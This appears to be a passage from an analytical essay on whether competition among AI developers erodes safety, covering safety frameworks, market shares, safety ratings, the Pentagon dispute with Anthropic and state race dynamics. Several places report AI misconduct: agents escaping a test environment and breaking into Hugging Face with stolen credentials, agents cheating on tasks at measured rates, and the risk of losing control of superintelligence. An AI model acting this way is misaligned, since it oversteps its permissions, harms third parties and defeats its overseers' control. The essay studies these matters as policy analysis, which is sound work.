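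The payoffs may explain why the higher ceiling made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 points. A single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even with a 90% ceiling, that move carries only a 10% risk, so it raises the expected total to about 99 points. The ceiling matters much more to a player who always plays unsafe, and few people can have worked this out during the game.

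Fernández Domingos and Han did not find the effects they expected, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player making an unsafe move were roughly twice as high if the rival had just made one. This association was smaller, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a separate analysis that allowed each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play. Part of it may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to their rivals.

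The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move if both players had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant, and in only one version of the full analysis. If the player's own last move had been unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. These findings were exploratory, so a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

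The game can show that some people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when they would bear the harm and caring less about danger doesn't explain their choice. But it doesn't establish that competition caused the unsafe play, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. Companies also differ from the participants in ways that could make them more or less likely to take risks. They have far more at stake, employ people to study the risks, and must answer to investors and regulators. Their mistakes can harm outsiders, which might make their managers more careful than the players, or less careful if others bear the losses.

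In the experiment, winners tended to have made unsafe moves more often than losers. But the rules made unsafe moves faster and better paid, so the apparent selection against caution rests on the assumption that carelessness helps a developer get ahead. Testing that assumption requires evidence from real companies.

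## What AI developers have done under competition

The record of competition between frontier developers covers only about three years. It begins in September 2023, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework. Since then developers have copied each other's safeguards, loosened some of their promises, and won or lost a great deal of business. Most explanations of these decisions come from the companies, which have reasons to describe their concessions as forced and their precautions as voluntary, so their actions are better evidence than their explanations.

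### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic built its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against the model's misuse and theft, or pause if it couldn't. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted the policy to bind its own staff and to start a race to the top, in which rivals would copy stronger safeguards. By its account this worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

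The dates mostly support Anthropic's account. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, but Google DeepMind didn't publish its framework until May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that another 11 companies had adopted such frameworks by March 2026.

Developers can arrive at similar policies without copying each other, as states can with armies, but the footnotes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contain direct evidence of borrowing. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that a recent framework from Meta partly informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

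A wish for acceptance explains this imitation better than the process Waltz had in mind, in which states copy a rival because it is winning. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made its commitment, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, and nobody could have attributed that modest success to a policy it had just published. Governments were asking developers for such policies at the time, and safety staff at different companies read the same research and sometimes change employers.

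Publishing a framework has become poor evidence of caution, because California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to do so. OpenAI (2026) now describes its legal compliance in a separate document and says its own framework includes practices that go beyond what the law currently requires.

### Substance or show

A government that copies a foreign army to become stronger spends money on things visitors never see. By the same reasoning, a developer that takes its framework seriously should accept expenses and delays that bring it little publicity.

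Anthropic has accepted some costs for safety. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, which is meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It did this while still unsure whether its models were dangerous enough to require it. Anthropic reports that some other companies then installed similar classifiers. If so, rivals copied a working safeguard as well as a written policy, which is stronger evidence of a race to the top. But Anthropic also describes the costs as reasonable, so the episode shows only that it would accept moderate costs.

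OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this threshold. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

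These measures took resources, and customers could not see most of them. Yet the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. It could argue that it had now specified those safeguards, and an outsider can hardly prove otherwise because OpenAI also decides what the standard requires. Astra was on the market by the autumn, so the precautions did not delay it for long.

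All the frameworks allow this discretion. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but argues that it is not much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

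Developers have also avoided obligations by deciding that those obligations did not apply. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that other companies had published their reports months late or not at all.

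Outside reviewers have begun to check the substance of companies' risk reports. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing aims of their own was low as of July 2026. But METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Anthropic had published a risk report, as its policy required, but the report did not establish that its precautions would be enough for stronger models. This evidence suggests that the frameworks have some effect on what companies do, though they have mostly constrained companies where the sacrifice was manageable.

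### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its safeguards against a kind of danger if another developer releases a model that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a model and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and provide information to prove that it is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes at the frontier of AI development.

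Critics saw the start of a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company was quietly reducing its commitments, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing clearer categories of risk.

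The conditions are stricter than the critics implied, but OpenAI would measure any added risk against a world that the rival had already made more dangerous. If terrorists can get what they want from an unguarded model, a second model with weak safeguards adds little risk, and a third adds even less. Each developer could truthfully claim that relaxing its own safeguards made no meaningful difference. The promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far safeguards can fall, but almost any safeguard would satisfy it if the rival has none.

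Escape clauses can spread among rivals just as safeguards can, and OpenAI may have borrowed its clause from Anthropic. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, published in October 2024, went much further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's clause followed six months later. In the same document, OpenAI credits Anthropic's updated policy for another feature but not for this clause, so the borrowing is an inference.

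### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with a third version. The earlier versions presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved some of the most demanding measures into the second group, including security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model. It kept the safeguards already in place and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

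Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor, citing TIME magazine, quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

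Anthropic also gives reasons that have less to do with competition. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so reaching one had not alarmed other companies or governments as it had hoped. Governments had moved slowly, and no single company could put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. It cites a RAND report which found that the highest level of protection against theft by the most capable states was not yet possible. Williams and Freund mention another argument from the company's side, that if declaring a model dangerous obliges a company to stop, its staff have a motive not to declare it.

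The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed its policy to avoid a penalty that, by its own account, no developer has suffered. The argument that markets select against cautious developers therefore lacks a direct test, because no frontier developer has stopped for safety long enough to show what would happen to it.

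In place of the old commitment, Anthropic made three that depend on its competitors. The table sets them beside OpenAI's clause.

| Company | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, if it meets the conditions described above |
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
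| Anthropic | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those rivals' safeguards, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic | Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed, probably because AI was doing the research. Until then, only the last commitment applies, and it covers only safeguards that Anthropic can adopt about as easily as its rival can.

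The first commitment resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader uses its lead to be safer. The second resembles the conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found could sustain itself. But neither commitment covers a close race in which one strong competitor is careless, which is when those models predict the most danger. The second applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless one cancels it. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to pause in them.

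The two companies also start from different levels of protection. OpenAI starts high and may come down. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to do the same, but now starts lower and goes up if its rivals do or if it is clearly ahead. Under Anthropic's new approach, a company that is unsure what its rivals are doing keeps the weaker safeguards, rather than the stronger ones it would have kept under the old approach.

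Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They came to view it more favourably because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic does.

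### Selection, imitation or anticipation

The rewrite was most likely driven by anticipation. Anthropic expected its next safeguards to be more burdensome than its last, and expected to bear that burden alone. Finland similarly applied to join NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine, without waiting to be attacked itself. In the Price equation, the rewrite counts as a change within a firm. It was not selection, which would have required Anthropic to lose ground because of its caution, because the company was growing fast. Imitation does not fit very well either, since Anthropic did not point to any competitor that had prospered by dropping a similar promise.

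The timing supports this account better than the idea that companies cut safety when they fall behind. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic still had the binding commitment in September 2025, when investors valued the company at $183 billion, and dropped it when the company was worth $380 billion. Tech Trenches draws no conclusion about cause. But a company under immediate pressure would have been more likely to drop an expensive promise when it was small and short of money, whereas Anthropic dropped this one as its models approached the point where keeping it might have become expensive.

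The timing also fits a less flattering explanation. As a company grows, a pause puts more revenue at risk and disappoints more powerful investors, so its managers may find reasons to avoid one whatever their rivals do. A company that simply wanted the money would also say that its competitors would overtake it. A company's later behaviour could help show which explanation is right. If it sincerely fears its rivals, it should restore its commitments when they adopt similar ones, and should want laws that bind them all. The criticism that Anthropic's lobbying falls short of what its own reasoning calls for therefore counts somewhat against the view that its fear is sincere, though Williams and Freund accept that the political climate makes such lobbying difficult.

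Either way, competition can weaken a commitment even if no developer loses business. A study that tracked only customer gains and losses would therefore miss the most important change in Anthropic's policy.

### Whether caution has cost Anthropic its position

Anthropic, the developer best known for caution, is not falling behind, which suggests that markets do not select strongly against caution. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation by June 2026, while OpenAI faced reports that it had missed some internal targets for revenue and users. OpenAI's finance chief replied that demand was soaring. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall in November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

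Anthropic also gained customers during the years when its policy was strictest. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated in December 2025 that the company's share of business spending on language models had risen from 12% in 2023 to 40%. OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%, and Google's had risen from 7% to 21%. In programming, the largest business use, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives Anthropic 54% of the market. If Anthropic was the most cautious of these developers, its gain in share moved the selection term towards caution.

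The Price equation doesn't explain why Anthropic grew, however, and caution is probably not the main reason. PitchBook attributes the company's strength to Claude Code, a programming tool that customers have built deeply into their systems. Benchmark leads last only six to twelve months, by its estimate, whereas the cost of switching suppliers persists. A developer with such customers can withstand some delay. Anthropic might have grown even faster with less safety work, or its reputation might have won over some of these businesses, and the market shares are compatible with both.

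Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, provides the most detailed financial evidence. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, which makes it more reliable than a blog post but also encourages them to list every conceivable danger. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If so, insurance would not make up for the limits of legal liability.

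*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows the industry, finds that Anthropic has few immediate money worries. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. That growth was disappointing by the industry's standards, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in those months.

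He blames several unpopular Claude models, the quality of Astra and customers' problems with data retention for Fable. Only the last could result from caution, and only if Anthropic keeps the data to detect misuse. Anthropic most clearly gave up sales in its dealings with the US government, over limits on military use. Having weaker models for a few months is ordinary bad luck or bad judgement, but it shifted a great deal of business, so a smaller effect of safety work would be hard to detect in the same figures.

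Mowshowitz's reading suggests two reasons caution could become much harder for Anthropic. First, the company has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times the cash it holds, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. During a long pause, it would still owe that money but would lack the new products meant to cover it. Second, it told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Automated AI research also triggers the strictest part of its safety policy, so its success depends on reaching the threshold at which the first two of its conditional commitments might require it to stop. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

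### What safety ratings measure

All of this assumes that Anthropic is the most cautious of the leading developers, which is hard to establish. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. By this measure, the safer companies were also among the commercially stronger ones. But the grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and richer companies can afford to publish more. The Institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, though it has no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

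The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan (2026), records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. In early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from the company formerly known as xAI, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

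The two models that Artificial Analysis ranked highest overall also cheated least, so honest behaviour is compatible with commercial success. One would expect this for a fault that customers can see, such as a faked repair to a program. The cheating rates are much weaker evidence about precautions against rare catastrophes.

They also undermine the idea that each company has one level of caution. Google's two models differ far more from each other than Gemini 4 Neon does from the leaders. OpenAI has the most honest model by Gray Swan's count, yet its agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026. A developer's caution may vary with the danger, or it may take more care with its best model than with a cheap one. Selection can act only on traits that last, and no rating has yet followed the same measure of caution in the same companies for long enough to show that caution lasts.

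A safety-conscious developer is defined partly by what it sacrifices for safety, and none of these measures shows that sacrifice. Measuring it would require knowing how long a company delayed a release for testing or how many sales it lost because of a safeguard, and companies seldom publish either. The small number of developers also makes it harder to rule out chance. If caution had no effect on growth, the most cautious of five companies would still be the fastest-growing one time in five. Anthropic's success is therefore good evidence against the claim that cautious developers cannot survive in this market, but very weak evidence that caution helps.

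### Developers that left the frontier

Studying only the surviving companies could miss a penalty for caution that shows up among those that dropped out. The best-known cases are Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, three start-ups that trained their own large models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, less than a year after the company had raised $1.3 billion. Amazon did much the same with Adept in June, and Google with Character.AI in August. In each case the start-up survived in name and the buyer paid to license its technology, so official statistics would not record an exit.

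Money seems to have mattered much more than caution in determining which companies left the frontier. Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising. Inflection had a chatbot that people liked but little revenue relative to its training costs. Character.AI had millions of users, many of them young, and families have since sued it over harm to teenagers, so excessive caution is unlikely to be why it left. The market selected for access to computing power and for a rich parent company or patient investors.

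xAI, the developer of Grok, supports the same conclusion. It had low safety grades and became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, but Elon Musk controlled both companies, and the merger gave xAI a stronger source of funds. If the grades are right, xAI was careless and still continued to develop frontier models.

Investors have sometimes backed caution too. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and investors valued it at $32 billion the following year. The company has no customers to lose by being slow, but it can still lose its investors, and a founder with a lesser reputation would probably not have found any. As with worker-managed firms, lists of exits leave out the cautious developers that never raised enough money to start.

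### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also become less cautious if its cautious people leave, lose influence or stop speaking up. The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI is the most public recent case that might be an example. It followed a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate.

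The dismissals became public on 1 October. Two of the researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but did not disclose the details.

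The researchers dispute this. Korbak reports that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He says communicating with METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says it had given her access to the email for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter of 8 October, the researchers denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and wrote that the company's handling of the affair had made other employees afraid to speak up.

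Nobody outside the company can decide between these accounts. OpenAI has not published its evidence, perhaps for legitimate privacy reasons, and the researchers have an interest in protecting their reputations. The dismissals are an example of selection within a firm if the researchers are right that caution lowered their chances of staying, but they were ordinary discipline if OpenAI is right. Three people are too few to change a large company directly. The dismissals could have a much greater effect on the remaining employees, depending on what they believe happened, whichever account is true. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to report a suspected violation, but that right is of little use to employees who expect to lose their jobs for using it.

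Testing whether OpenAI selects against caution would require several years of data on how often safety staff and other staff leave or are promoted, and how much computing power each group receives. Even if OpenAI does select against caution, the people it loses may strengthen another company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and they built its strongest competitor. Selection against cautious people within one firm can therefore increase the variety among firms.

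The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators less access. Either step would affect rivals such as Anthropic too, which has promised to match its competitors' precautions only if it has strong evidence of them. Anthropic can hardly get such evidence from companies that report only on themselves.

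## Governments as selectors of AI developers

Waltz compared states with firms, but he noted in 1979 that a firm's survival depends on its own efforts only "within limits established by law". His examples included food and drug standards, antitrust rules and laws against shooting a competitor. States have no such limits, because there is no authority above them to enforce any. A government can set limits for firms, and so decide which conduct is profitable. For example, if a city bans shops from the street where shoe stores do best, the stores that survive will cluster somewhere else.

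Governments can change what is profitable for AI developers by making rules and choosing what to buy. Some recent government decisions favour caution, and others penalize it.

### Legal minimums

When a law requires every developer to take a precaution, a careless one can no longer save money by skipping it. If a law set a minimum of 10% for the three hypothetical firms that devoted 20%, 10% and 5% of their effort to safety, firm C would have to double its effort, and the average would rise from 13% to 14%. The variance would fall from 36 to 24. If the market penalized each point of safety effort as heavily as before, selection would then lower the average by about 0.83 points instead of 1.25. The most careful firm would not have to change anything, but its least careful rival would have a smaller advantage over it.

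Few such laws exist. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

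Both laws mildly favour caution. They make careless developers spend money on things that careful ones already did, but neither forbids a company from selling a dangerous model. New York's legislature had passed a version that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omitted the ban. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which equals eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

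SB 53 may even discourage one kind of caution, which is making precise promises that outsiders can check. The law penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so a developer that makes precise promises takes a legal risk that a developer with vague ones avoids.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. It also sets duties, such as human oversight and record-keeping, for "high-risk" uses of AI in fields like hiring, credit and education. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

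The postponement penalized companies that had prepared on time, because they had spent money at least sixteen months before they needed to, while rivals that bet on a delay had kept theirs. Companies may well remember this when the next deadline approaches. But the effect on frontier developers is limited, because the postponed duties fall mainly on businesses that build or use particular applications. The same amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that make fake nude images of real people.

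### The dispute over military uses of Claude

The clearest case of a government penalizing a precaution involves purchasing by the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Most of the facts are undisputed, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets them out in detail.

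American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

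In the autumn of 2025, the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Of the Department's actions, this order selected most directly against caution, because no vendor could sell it AI services without agreeing to drop any limits on lawful use. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Department would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke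 the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the Department would be treating Claude as too dangerous to buy in one case and as essential in the other.

Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had replaced his company.

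In refusing, Anthropic fit the definition of a safety-conscious developer unusually well, because it gave up sales to prevent uses that the law allowed and the customer demanded. The definition fits its refusal on autonomous weapons better than its refusal on surveillance, which is as much a civil liberties issue as a safety one.

### Refusing to buy and forbidding others to

The lost agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A bank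 that dislikes a developer's terms can buy elsewhere, but it can't forbid thousands of other companies to deal with that developer.

Unlike Melos, Anthropic could go to court. A federal judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had used sovereign powers that go well beyond a customer's freedom to choose its suppliers. Nobody disputed that the Department had that freedom. The courts can therefore protect a cautious developer from a ban, but they cannot force the government to buy from it.

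The Department had also acted under a second statute, which sent part of the dispute to an appeals court in Washington. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The majority held that the Department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its stated restrictions.

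On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

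If Lin's ruling is right, the government punished Anthropic for arguing in public, and a developer that kept the same limits quietly might have lost only its contract. If the appeals court is right, the limits themselves can justify excluding a supplier, so any developer with similar limits risks exclusion.

Lin had good evidence for her reading. The Department had not treated the restrictions as a security risk in the two years they had been in place. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the Department's chief negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

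The government's defenders also have a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that a vital supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. The negotiator said Anthropic wanted the Department to call it in real time to ask for an exception. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable. That is a reason to buy another model, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work.

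Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Developers that never have such a dispute may still learn from this one and drop their limits before anybody asks. The penalty on one firm would then have caused changes within others.

The government's power to punish caution also depends on how much it needs the product. In April, while the litigation continued, Anthropic discussed its new model Mythos with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing, but this doesn't show that the company could have withstood the widest measures, because Lin had suspended them within four weeks.

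### When governments compete

Firms compete under law, which distinguishes a market from international politics, but the governments that make the law compete under anarchy. If a state's power depends on AI, a government that slows its own developers gives its rivals an advantage. Each government may then keep its laws on developers weak, even if all governments would prefer strict rules for everyone.

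Matthew Rendall, whose theory of selection among states appeared earlier, and two philosophers warn of a race to the bottom in safety regulation as well as in companies' practices (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The paper quotes the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race with China. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in the name of American dominance in AI. A government worried about its rivals can therefore resist even laws as mild as California's.

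However, Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. The United States may therefore be helping to start the race it fears. Talk of a race also serves domestic interests. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals, which would benefit Meta whether or not China is racing.

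Rivalry can still leave a government in favour of some precautions. A government that fears China has good reason to want developers to protect their models from theft and to deny foreign enemies help with weapons. It has less reason to welcome delays or limits on what its own military may do. Rivalry may therefore favour developers that are careful about security but penalize those that move slowly out of caution.

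### Whether racing serves a state's own interests

Governments would have less reason to be lenient with developers if winning the AI race did not make their countries safer. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it would not, using the assumptions of those who want to race. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this and care above all about survival.

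On these assumptions, a state close to success threatens its rivals' survival, so they have reason to attack its data centres before it finishes. Better secrecy does not solve this problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the work have more reason to attack. Winning is also dangerous. A system that can defeat the armies of great powers would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them little time to learn how to keep control. Even if they succeed, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens, which could destroy the democracy that an American victory was supposed to protect.

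Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back too. The table shows one state's payoffs in their example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice here only if the rival also races. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint has the higher expected payoff when 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* only has to exceed 1/9, or about 11%.

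Another example in the same work is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers losing control and a Chinese victory equally bad, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. The difference between 11% and 90% comes entirely from the assumed risks and payoffs, which nobody has measured. The argument shows that restraint can serve a state's own interests, but not that states will trust each other enough to choose it.

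Katzke and Futerman hope that inspections can provide this trust, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This now seems optimistic, since leading developers sell their most capable models to the public and also use them for AI research. A single data centre could serve both purposes.

Deterrence might work where trust is lacking. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. They could secretly spoil its training runs or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Since every government knows this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would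 provoke them, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

If this deterrent works, a government gains little by letting its developers rush towards superintelligence, because a rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The government would then have less reason to exempt them from safety rules. But Katzke and Futerman expect the same threat of sabotage to lead to war. Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect precedent, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable whereas progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so a government could easily strike too early or too late.

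The deterrent is also aimed at bids for dominance, so it would do little about ordinary carelessness. Hendrycks and colleagues still want states to compete in the economic and military use of AI. A government could avoid provoking sabotage and still excuse its developers from testing whether their models help terrorists.

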